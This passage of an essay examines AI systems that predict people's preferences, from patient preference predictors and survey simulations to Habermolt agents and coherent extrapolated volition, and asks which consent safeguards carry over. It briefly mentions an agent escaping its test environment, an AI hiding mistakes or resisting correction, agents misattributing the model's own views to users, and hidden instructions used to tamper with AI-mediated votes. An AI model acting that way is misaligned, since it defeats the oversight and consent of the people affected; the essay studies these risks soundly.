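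These percentages can make surrogates look better at predicting than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imaginary strokes. In one scenario, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and the surrogates predicted the patients' answers 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The other five patients would have refused it, and only one of their surrogates predicted that.

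Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. In the drug scenario, kappa between patients and surrogates was 0.18. Surrogates were no better at predicting decisions about research. When the alternative to the drug was a standard randomised trial, surrogates correctly predicted only nine of the 43 patients who said they would join. For an adaptive trial, which changes its design as results come in, kappa was −0.02, about what guessing would produce.

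*Intensive care unit patients' opinion on enrollment in clinical research*, a Brazilian survey of 208 intensive-care patients and their representatives, found agreement between the two groups that might also be no better than chance (kappa 0.11). It is a weaker test of prediction because the representatives said whether they would authorise research, not what they thought the patient would say. Eighty-seven per cent of representatives would have authorised it, but 74 per cent of patients were willing to take part. The representatives would therefore have enrolled too many people, unlike the surrogates in the standard-trial scenario, who would have enrolled too few.

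Being willing to join research in general is also a poor guide to what someone thinks of a particular study. Among the Brazilian patients who were willing in principle, 93 per cent would have let researchers use their medical records, but only 64 per cent would have tried a new drug and 59 per cent a new operation.

Some surrogates may be inaccurate because they are not trying to predict the patient's choice. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Five said they had done what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

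### Predicting one patient's choice

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a statistical rule that used no information about the individual patient could predict her choices as well as her family could. They based the rule on American opinion polls. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she will refuse. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are higher than the 68 per cent in the full review, probably because these scenarios, which mostly involved familiar situations such as being in a coma, were easier.

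In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which preferences. When a patient could no longer decide, a doctor would enter her characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate how likely she was to want the treatment.

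Suppose a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. If a survey showed that 90 per cent of similar men would refuse antibiotics in his condition, Shalowitz and colleagues would count this as strong evidence that he would refuse them. The family could treat the prediction as advice, or the hospital could follow it instead of asking them. People could also say in advance whether they would rather have a relative decide or have the hospital follow the prediction. This would give patients some say over the method, even if they had never considered the particular treatment.

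*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reported the first version to use machine learning. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third also drew on people's individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, but even the best, at 70.6 per cent accuracy, was wrong about nearly three people in ten.

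Some critics thought that using even an accurate predictor of this kind would not respect the patient, because it would base her treatment on what people like her want. In reply, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a personalised version, the P4. Developers would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, which *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes as her digital footprint, including her social media. The model would predict her choice from what she had said and done. In Enoch's terms, the aim would be to find her own deep commitments.

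Nobody has yet fully tested a P4. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they are still working on a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that participants and an early prototype agreed 86.7 per cent of the time. But the project is designed to help users think through their decisions, so this figure may not be comparable with the accuracy of predictions made without the person's help.

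Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They created 50 artificial patients from the answers of people who had had cancer. Each patient chose between two treatments 48 times, weighing survival against side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a separate experiment, it scored 53 per cent after five examples, barely better than chance, and 64 per cent after ten. Further examples helped little. It did best when the two treatments were very different. The test probably understates what newer models can do, but artificial patients may be more consistent than real ones, and so easier to predict.

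Earp and colleagues acknowledge that all these tests measure only what healthy or recovering people say about imaginary situations. If a real patient dies, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide, and comparing the forecast with what they say shortly beforehand.

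They also mention a suggestion by other researchers that avoids the problem. The model could draft instructions for a patient while she is still well, and she could correct and approve them. Her instructions would then be actual consent or refusal, and the forecast would only have helped to draft them. So far this is only a proposal. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, developers are racing to build increasingly personalised predictors, hoping that more detailed data and AI methods will make the forecasts more accurate.

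### Simulating a survey

Forecasting a public's verdict requires predicting the answers of many people. The simplest way is to give a language model a description of an imaginary respondent, such as a 58-year-old Republican woman in rural Ohio, and ask it to answer a survey question as she would. The researcher repeats this for thousands of imaginary people whose demographics match the real population's, then adds up the answers. This costs little and takes minutes, but every respondent is a stereotype the model learned from its training data.

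A more careful method bases each simulation on an interview with a real person. In 2024 the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then predicted that person's answers to a long social survey. The predictions matched people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. When people took the same survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 per cent of the time. The accuracy of about 85 per cent that Earp and colleagues cite is the first figure divided by the second, not the share of answers the model predicted correctly.

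The comparison is fair, since no forecaster can be expected to predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But it also shows how unstable the answers are. Nearly a fifth changed within two weeks, even though nothing had happened in between. If a machine had acted on the first answers, many people would have disagreed with it two weeks later.

Good average accuracy can hide large errors about particular groups. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and her colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people, much less accurately than others. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group only partly corrected this. Park's team found that basing simulations on interviews instead of demographic descriptions made accuracy more equal across racial and political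 groups, though some differences remained. Interviews help because the model no longer has to infer a person's views from her age and race, but finding and interviewing all those people removes much of the saving.

Opinions on new questions are even harder to predict. Nathan Sanders, Alex Ulinich and Bruce Schneier polled ChatGPT in 2023 about American politics. It reproduced the gap between liberals and conservatives well on familiar issues such as abortion, but not on American involvement in the war in Ukraine, which began after most of its training data was written. The model predicted that liberals would be more opposed than conservatives, as they had been to earlier wars, but they were more supportive.

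A newer model's training data will cover that war, but the next surprise will cause the same problem. Even a high score on past surveys is uncertain evidence, because the training data may have included the published results. The water-sharing scheme that no council has discussed is new in a stronger sense, because people have not yet formed opinions about it. The only way to check a forecast of their opinions is to explain the scheme to some of them and ask.

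In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a system that both predicts people's views and asks for them. An AI interviewer spoke to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their experience of issues such as the minimum wage. A language model picked out the relevant passages and predicted each person's support for a proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants voted on the proposal and then saw their predicted position on a chart, next to a button for disputing it. They could also listen to recordings of people with other views.

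In one experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the chart still trusted the process more and rated it as more legitimate. This suggests that people mind losing less if they have heard from the other side. It does not show that the predictions were accurate, and it would be worrying if an attractive display made people accept inaccurate ones.

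Language models can also help researchers analyze answers that people have already given. In 2025 researchers used them to classify interviews from community consultation about emergency research. This required no prediction of what anyone would say, and a researcher who doubted a classification could check the transcript.

### An election with predicted votes

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues described in 2024, uses predicted votes to help a group find common ground. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how public discussion can make laws legitimate. It works like this:

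1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings. It compares the drafts two at a time and can pick a winner even if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
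5. The members read the winning statement and criticise it, and the system produces revised statements in the same way.

The members don't cast the votes in step 4, but they write the opinions on which those votes are based and judge the results. In the British experiments, groups of up to five people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and ended up less divided. The researchers analyzed the system's components and found that the simulated election contributed most to this success. The initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the statements revised after criticism gave minorities somewhat more weight.

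The predictions in step 3 were better when the team had trained the model on real people's rankings. A fairly small, old model with this training did better than a much larger general-purpose one. So even this modest kind of prediction, about people who had just explained their views, relied on evidence of how people really vote. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who express themselves badly or write in non-standard English, in which case the system would in effect cast votes for them that they would not have cast themselves. The designers have suggested showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct any errors.

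### Deliberation without the people

A language model can also simulate the entire discussion. The user describes a policy problem and asks for a varied cast of characters, which the model divides into small groups. It then writes their conversation, in which they list the values at stake, propose solutions and weigh the pros and cons, and finishes with a report. In one trial run with GPT-4o on mental health in schools, the invented characters included a parent worried about fairness to poorer children, a teacher worried about privacy, and a student worried about counsellors who did not understand her culture.

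These points are sensible, and a school board might find the list useful. But nobody in the simulated conversation has a child at the school, so their agreement is not evidence that real parents would agree. Researchers could test such simulations by running them alongside real citizens' assemblies and comparing the results, such as whether opinions shift the same way in both. Even supporters mostly recommend the simulations for training facilitators or getting a quick idea of likely objections, and would leave decisions to people.

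*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name that represents real people in discussions they need not attend. Each user has an AI agent that interviews her and stores what it learns about her views. At intervals, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent her. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed, and can propose one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement, and all of this can happen without the user's knowledge.

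If an agent proposes a new statement later, the site puts it in the middle of all the other agents' rankings until those agents reconsider. The result therefore temporarily includes votes that neither the users nor their agents have cast.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, because they could not directly check whether the agents represented people correctly. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where identical texts would score 1. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began their opinion with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar.

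The most likely explanation is that the agents were partly giving the language model's usual view of the topic and attributing it to their users. The evidence is inconclusive because only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, and people who complete such an interview may have stronger views. But if this explanation is right, agreement among agents is not a reliable sign of agreement among people, because a hundred agents that share the same tendency can produce a large majority for something few of their users believe.

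Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, and found that Habermolt's represented the agents best. Here too, no user gave an opinion. The two language models that acted as judges often disagreed. One preferred the statements from a rival method to a standard summary in 26 per cent of cases, and the other did so in 87 per cent. The comparison also showed that statements that suited everyone tended to be vague, while those specific enough for a policymaker to use lost support.

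Users can correct everything their agent does. Once a week the site emails them about the action most likely to have misrepresented them, with a link for changing it. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Perhaps the other 83 were satisfied, but many may never have looked, like the Austrian who paid no attention to advertisements about organ donation. A correction also affects only the agent's later actions. If the agent has already expressed the same mistaken view in twenty discussions, the user has to find and correct each instance herself.

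### Proposals to act on the forecast

Habermolt's discussions do not bind anyone. Some writers on AI have proposed that a powerful system should choose its actions by predicting what people would want or approve of. Their proposals differ from each other, and from the systems already described, in whose verdict counts and whether that person ever gets to give it:

| System or proposal | Whose verdict | Imagined conditions | Does anyone answer for themselves? |
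|---|---|---|---|
| Patient preference predictor | One patient | She can make decisions again | Only if she recovers |
| Habermas Machine | Each member of a group | They have read the draft statements | Yes, before and after |
| Habermolt | Each absent user | They have joined the discussion | They can correct the agent, but few do |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | All of humanity | They are wiser and better informed | No, except perhaps one person with a veto |
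| Approval-directed agent | One overseer | They have thought about the action at length | Sometimes |
| Collective consent model | Everyone with a vote | None | Yes, beforehand |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004 as a goal for a machine far more intelligent than people. He begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

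Yudkowsky extended this reasoning to everyone, and to much more than missing facts. An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky considered letting one person, called the Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to reject it, but he did not plan a vote on the result.

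Fred, like the man on the unstable bridge, keeps the same aims when he learns a fact. The wider conditions, under which people have also thought faster and grown up together for longer, could change their aims completely. It would then be hard to say whether the machine was still predicting what we want or what different, better people would want. Researchers can compare a surrogate's answer with the patient's, but they can't check this forecast, because no one can interview humanity as it would be under those conditions.

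In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more modest proposal, involving an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no other goal, so if it correctly predicts that Hugh would disapprove of it hiding a mistake or resisting correction, it won't do so, even if that would help it finish a task.

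Hugh can test this forecast by stopping to consider some of the actions and actually rating them, and Arthur can also learn from those ratings. This is harder for actions that Hugh could not understand however long he thought about them. Christiano suggests giving him AI assistance when he rates them, but then the verdict depends partly on the assistant. An approval-directed agent also predicts only its overseer's approval. If Arthur managed the region's water, Hugh's approval would not show that the residents agreed unless Hugh had found out what they wanted.

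### Deriving a society's consent from individual answers

In the model in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), each person ranks the options and marks those she finds acceptable. The model then determines the options society consents to, which may be all or none of them. Somebody else later chooses among those options.

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for ruling out an option: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option is available. To see how these work, suppose ten people vote on how their region should get through a drought. Seven live in the town and three are farmers, and the members of each group agree with each other.

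| Plan | Town's ranking | Farmers' ranking | People who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the farms | 1st | 5th | 7 |
| Halve the farms' water | 2nd | 4th | 7 |
| Cut everyone's water by a fifth | 3rd | 3rd | 10 |
| Ban garden watering | 4th | 2nd | 3 |
| Halve the town's water | 5th | 1st | 3 |

The simplest rule is a threshold. If society consents to whatever at least half the voters accept, the first three plans pass. The farmers can then lose all their water, because a threshold depends only on how many people object, not on how strongly they object or whether they object together.

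The *disapproval veto core* gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block a plan if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer a large enough share of the plans on the list to it. For a group with 30 per cent of the voters, that share must be more than 70 per cent. The farmers prefer four of the five plans (80 per cent) to the one that cuts off their water, so they can block that plan. They prefer only three of the five (60 per cent) to the one that halves their water, so that plan survives. The town blocks the last two.

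This rule can let through options that hardly anyone accepts if the objectors do not agree on enough alternatives. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer the *approval-weighted veto core*, which guarantees that at least half the voters accept each surviving option. It divides the number of objectors by the number of people who accept the plan, instead of by the total number of voters. With three farmers objecting and seven townspeople accepting, the result is 43 per cent, so the farmers now need to prefer only just over 57 per cent of the list to the halving of their water, and they can block that plan too. That leaves the plan to cut everyone's water by a fifth. The third principle gives the same answer, since everyone accepts this plan and somebody objects to each of the others.

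Dong and colleagues also tested the rules on real data, including 319 cases in which people had judged AI-generated answers to ethical questions. In 50 of these cases, majority approval allowed an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52, the proportional veto allowed an answer that fewer than half the people accepted. So the choice of rule can change which answers are allowed, even when everyone's views are known.

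The outcome also depends on who writes the list of plans. Suppose someone adds a sixth plan that the farmers like even less than having their water cut off, such as seizing their land. The farmers can block the seizure, but they can no longer block the water cutoff, because they now prefer only four of the six plans (67 per cent) to it, which is too few under the proportional veto. An AI that wrote the list could cause this unintentionally.

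In the model, people report their own views truthfully. If an AI predicted those views instead, a small error could remove a minority's protection. Suppose the AI is right about everyone's views on the original five plans, except that it wrongly predicts one farmer would accept cutting off the farms. The other two farmers are 20 per cent of the voters, so to veto that plan under the proportional veto, they would have to prefer more than 80 per cent of the plans to that one. They prefer exactly 80 per cent, so their veto fails. An AI that was right about each person 80 per cent of the time would do better than the surrogates in most of the studies, but if its errors were independent, it would be right about all three farmers only about half the time. The same errors would usually leave the town's majority intact.

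## Which safeguards carry over to an AI acting on predicted verdicts

Officials make most of the decisions that affect a region's residents without asking them. An official deciding when to lower a reservoir or close a road guesses what the public will tolerate. The case for letting an AI act on predicted verdicts starts with the argument that if someone is going to guess anyway, the region may as well use the best guess available. A system that has learned from thousands of interviews may guess better than an official.

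An AI that predicts people's verdicts might also do better than the usual ways of asking them. The Cosmos Institute is mostly critical of using AI in politics, but its *Politics Cannot be Simulated* accepts that a vote or a poll captures very little of what each citizen thinks. Surveys also miss people, as the organisers of emergency trials missed many of the men and black patients they later enrolled. Lazar and Manuali's *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) argues for keeping language models out of formal political decisions, but grants that politicians often represent their voters badly and that AI agents could follow voters' preferences more faithfully.

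Medicine already allows people to act without the patient's answer. Surgeons in England may treat a dead person's silence as consent to organ donation, and American ambulance crews may enrol a dying patient in a trial without consent. Given these precedents, it would be odd to require a water authority always to wait for the public's answer.

This is a good argument for using forecasts to inform decisions, but a less convincing one for letting the system decide, because the official's permission to act doesn't come from guessing well. She holds her post under a law, and the council can dismiss her. Surgeons and emergency researchers also work under conditions, and an AI can't claim the same permission without meeting those conditions or finding a substitute for them.

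### Could anyone have asked?

The Code of Federal Regulations lets researchers proceed without consent only if the patient can't answer, nobody can speak for her in time, and there was no reasonable way to identify her beforehand. For a public, the matching conditions would be that the residents can't answer in time, their council can't answer for them in time, and nobody could have asked them earlier.

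The plan for sharing water in a drought meets none of the conditions. A drought builds up over months, the residents are awake, and the council can meet next week. If a tanker overturns at three in the morning and its chemicals will reach the town's water intake in forty minutes, nobody can hold a vote in time. But the region could have decided years ago what to do about spills, so even this case meets the last condition only if something about the spill was hard to foresee.

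For emergency research, the most important difference between a society and an unconscious patient is that the society can usually answer, although asking it takes time and money.

Organ donation is not a much better precedent, because people in England have been able to object since 2020 to a known rule about their own bodies, while residents have had no chance to object to a scheme that an AI has only just devised.

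AI is also making it cheaper to ask residents directly. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a disputed piece of land, which a city government could not have managed before. A region that can afford to forecast its residents' opinions can probably afford to collect them. Weinberg warns that automated summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may fold their worry into a general category or drop it. Somebody can still go back and read those 200 comments, whereas if a forecast misses the same worry, there may be no record of it to check.

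The region also doesn't have to ask every resident to test a forecast. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents answered, the result would normally be within about three percentage points of the result from asking everyone. Such a survey is a cheap way to catch a bad forecast, but it doesn't give permission on behalf of the residents who weren't asked.

### Who gains, and how far the permission reaches

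Emergency research must offer each patient the prospect of direct benefit. Collective decisions rarely offer everyone that prospect, because they usually leave some people worse off. For example, cutting everyone's water by a fifth may be the best plan for the region but still ruin one farmer's crop.

A strict version of the safeguard would let an AI act only if every identifiable group could expect to do better than if nobody acted. Closing the intake before the chemicals arrive might pass, since nobody wants to drink them. Most policies would fail, including many good ones. Organ donation would also fail, because a dead donor gains nothing, but it can be defended on the grounds that she loses little and could have objected while alive. Neither defense applies to an AI that imposes a serious loss on people who could not object. Somebody other than the operator should judge who benefits.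 In the PolyHeme trial, critics suspected that patients were being exposed to extra risk mainly for the benefit of soldiers.

The permission also has to be narrow, as it is in American emergency research, where each trial needs its own application. AI systems are harder to confine because the same model can do many jobs. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) discusses an actor who lets a company use recordings of his voice to narrate audiobooks. The resulting model could also make his voice endorse a politician or give financial advice, and he could not have foreseen every use when he agreed. Permission to act on forecasts could expand similarly. A system that predicts what residents think about water can, with little extra work, predict what they think about policing. It is more practical to limit what the system controls than what it can predict. If it can only open and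 close certain valves, it cannot act on its predictions about policing.

Forecasts are least reliable for new options, so these should go back to the public, just as England requires explicit consent for a face transplant. For an AI, a regulator would have to list the actions the system may take and treat everything else as new. England instead listed the transplants that deemed consent does not cover, which was feasible because a body has a limited number of parts, but nobody can list in advance everything an AI might devise. Listing the permitted actions would sometimes send a trivial matter to the council, but it would avoid relying on the AI to detect when its own plan is unusual.

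### Who gave permission to rely on the forecast?

Parliament and the FDA, after consulting the public, gave surgeons and emergency researchers permission to act without an answer from the patient. The patient's consent may be hypothetical, but the surgeons and researchers did not decide for themselves that they could act on it.

Actual authorisation of this kind answers part of the objection about sovereignty, or having the last say. Suppose the colleague who wants you to ask before taking a book once told you to help yourself whenever he was out. If you then take one without asking while he is out, he has still had his say, because he set the rule for his own books. A public can give similar permission by passing a law that lets an AI system adjust reservoirs within stated limits.

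An AI can't supply this authorisation by predicting that the legislature would grant it. It would need permission to act on that prediction too, and predicting that permission would raise the same question again, so somebody has to actually decide to let the AI act on predictions.

What a legislature can authorise is also limited. It speaks for people who voted against it as well, so it can't hand over powers it doesn't have, such as the power to ignore their basic rights. It should also be able to withdraw the permission, as Brazil did with presumed consent. If a government gave a system so much control that repeal no longer worked, later citizens would be bound by a decision they could not change, however freely an earlier generation had made it. Tyrrell made a related argument that nobody can validly sell himself completely into another's power.

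Companies can't authorise themselves either. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say who would check that developers kept to the limits or what would happen to a developer that broke them. They rightly said that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but an agreement among companies would not be society's decision.

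### Nobody can opt out of a reservoir alone

In England, a person who objects to the organ donation law can register a refusal, and others can still donate. A register of objections can't give a similar individual exemption to a farmer who objects to a plan for sharing water, because the plan either stops for everyone or goes ahead and applies to her too.

As a substitute, the region could suspend a plan and hold a vote if, say, 5 per cent of residents objected within two weeks. Or it could use a proportional veto like the one Dong and colleagues studied, which would let a small group block plans that were especially bad for it. Both would protect groups that are large enough or organised enough to use them. A single farmer with an unusual problem would still have to persuade other people, as she does in ordinary politics.

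A person might at least be able to refuse to let the system use her personal data. Even this is difficult, according to Pistilli and Trevelin, because her data still influences a trained model after she withdraws consent, and removing that influence may require retraining the model. If the operator did remove the data of everyone who withdrew, the forecast would draw on people who trust the system, since those who distrust it are the most likely to withdraw. Predicted support would then rise every time an opponent left. The operator would have to correct for this, perhaps by counting withdrawals as probable objections.

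### Telling people in time to change course

Telling people afterwards what was done is a safeguard that carries over easily, at least in principle. A hospital may struggle to find an unconscious patient's family, whereas a water authority has its customers' addresses and could tell all of them within a day what the system did, what it predicted they would say and which other plans it considered. But people may not notice such messages or act on them, as the PAMPer trial and Habermolt suggest.

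Weinberg recommends showing participants in a consultation how the software categorised their contributions and letting them report mistakes. An operator could likewise show each resident what the system had predicted about her. That would help her correct the next decision, but it might come too late to change the current one.

Whether people can withdraw depends on what the system has done. If it changes the hours for watering gardens, the council can change them back tomorrow. If a farmer loses a crop, the region can compensate her. If the system pumps so much groundwater that the land sinks, nobody can raise it again.

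Medicine allows some irreversible acts. Ruth, the cyclist in the bleeding trial, received her only dose before she could refuse it, but waiting also risked irreversible harm because she might have died. Delay is irreversible in organ donation too, since the organs are useless once the donor is buried. In most political decisions, waiting a month for a vote leaves every option open. Acting irreversibly without asking is much easier to defend when delay would also do permanent damage, for example if an orchard will die before the council can meet. Even then, the system should prefer a reversible step that keeps the orchard alive until the meeting.

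### Someone else has to be able to stop it

An AI's monitors should look at what happens to people, as the committee that stopped the first trial under the American emergency rule did. Forecasts and polls may contain the same mistake the monitors are supposed to catch. If three farms fail in the first month, it doesn't matter that the system still predicts 80 per cent approval.

The monitors would need access to the records and a way to stop the system without relying on its operator or the AI. This is easy to build for valves, but it is harder to find people who can do the monitoring. Weinberg reports that most public bodies lack the technical staff to evaluate AI tools for public deliberation, and that they often waive their right to audit them or use it badly. A council that can't check how software summarises comments is not ready to supervise software that acts on them. There is also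 no international certification for AI deliberation tools, although there are monitoring norms for electoral technology.

According to Constantin, OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that a developer can stop its own system, but the disadvantage is a reason not to leave that decision to the developer.

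### When is it worth asking?

Even with all these safeguards, somebody must decide when a question is worth putting to the public. A simple rule illustrates the trade-off. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, *L* the loss if the system acts on a wrong forecast, and *C* the cost of asking, including the cost of delay. If the system acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, the region pays *C* and, for simplicity, always gets the right answer. So the system should act without asking only if

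(1 − *p*) × *L* < *C*.

*L* and *C* can be in any common unit, such as millions of dollars.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *C* | (1 − *p*) × *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing water in a drought | 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 5 | Ask |
| Changing the hours for watering gardens | 0.95 | 20 | 2 | 1 | Act |
| The same change, with a worse forecast | 0.85 | 20 | 2 | 3 | Ask |
| Closing the intake before a spill arrives | 0.95 | 100 | 50 | 5 | Act |

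With *p* at 0.95 and *C* at 2, the dividing line is a loss of 40. The spill is like the transfusion case. The possible loss is as large as in the drought, but people might drink contaminated water while waiting for an answer.

The rule depends on accurate numbers. A ten-point error in *p* is enough to change the answer about the watering hours, and an operator who wants to act has a motive to overstate the accuracy of its forecasts and the burden of asking. An outside body should therefore set the numbers, and it should base *p* on the forecaster's record with questions as new as this one.

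The rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Suppose the system makes 100 decisions like the one about watering hours. On average, it would get five wrong, for a total loss of 100, compared with 200 from asking every time. The region as a whole loses less, but if the forecasts are worst for farmers, the same few families may suffer from most of the mistakes. Even when the system correctly forecasts the majority's verdict, the decision can ruin someone in the minority, and the calculation doesn't include that loss.

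### Asking when the answer is certain

If *p* is 1, the expected loss is zero and the rule never recommends asking unless asking is no burden. This can't be right, for the same reason that you can't take your colleague's book without asking. In Enoch's terms, even a perfect forecast can secure only non-alienation, not sovereignty.

We can add a term, *S*, for what people lose when somebody else makes a decision that belongs to them. They lose it whether or not the forecast is right, so the system should act without asking only if

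(1 − *p*) × *L* + *S* < *C*.

If *S* is 3 and *C* is 2, the system should ask even when *p* is 1. In the spill, the left side is 8 and *C* is 50, so the system should still act. For decisions that the public has actually delegated, *S* may be close to zero, since people have already had a say in who decides.

Nobody knows how to measure *S*, and some people would object to assigning it a value. They think self-determination limits which decisions a government may hand over, and that efficiency matters only once those limits are set. In practice this view and the formula often agree, because both let the system act alone within limits that the public has set. They disagree about very expensive questions that the public has not delegated, because the formula lets the system decide these anyway if *C* is high enough.

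In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about a similar question, whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, both spoke against such a handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished AI governing a society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios, which had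 published Mills's report, stood by it.

Supporters of a handover also argue that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer, people should drive much less. But the passenger still chooses the destination, and crash statistics are evidence only about who should steer. Mills also reports an earlier remark by Amodei that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, which is what *S* is meant to capture.

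Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, thinks the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over from people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. If he is right, their silence is a poor sign of consent, since people who see no point in objecting may stay silent without agreeing.

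### Does politics only produce decisions?

Even an accurate forecast produces only a decision. The Cosmos Institute argues that taking part in politics also forms citizens, by giving them practice in judging public questions and living with the results. In ancient Athens, the citizen assembly met about 40 times a year, and most citizens spent a year on the council that set its agenda, although a few professional administrators could have decided faster. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to make mistakes about the law, but valued them because they taught people to take responsibility. Jurors would lose that lesson if a forecast replaced their deliberation, even if it predicted their verdict perfectly and saved everyone a week in court.

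One reply is that hardly anyone now takes part in government as Athenian citizens did. The Cosmos Institute accepts that modern states are too large for direct self-rule, and that collecting people's preferences better would be an improvement of its kind. Residents learn nothing from how an engineer runs the reservoir at night, so they would lose no practice if a machine ran it. Athens is also an awkward example because only about a tenth of the people under its authority could take part.

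This reply works for decisions that already exclude the public, but less well for school boards and village meetings. Tocqueville thought that people learned to govern themselves in large matters by practising on small ones, but *L* is low in small matters, so the formula favours acting without asking. A government that followed it strictly would automate the decisions on which citizens could most safely make mistakes. It could avoid this by leaving some of those decisions to residents, even when a forecast would be cheaper and more accurate.

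### Should a model vote for you?

Lazar and Manuali object more specifically to systems in which a language model predicts a citizen's preferences and stands in for her in group decisions. They think current models are not accurate enough for this, but they set that problem aside and ask what would be wrong with such systems even if the models were accurate enough.

Part of their answer is that someone on the losing side of an ordinary majority vote can see how the result came about, which gives her a reason to accept it. If a language model produces the result, she can't inspect or repeat the process. She also can't be sure that nobody tampered with it. When the stakes are high, people have a strong incentive to tamper, for example by hiding instructions in the text the model reads.

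Lazar and Manuali also think that politics should give people a chance to change their minds. A model that extrapolates from last year's survey treats people's preferences as fixed. A better model might predict who would change their mind after a debate, but without the debate itself, nobody's mind would have changed, and the two sides would understand each other no better. Lazar and Manuali value such debates for their own sake, as well as for the decisions they lead to.

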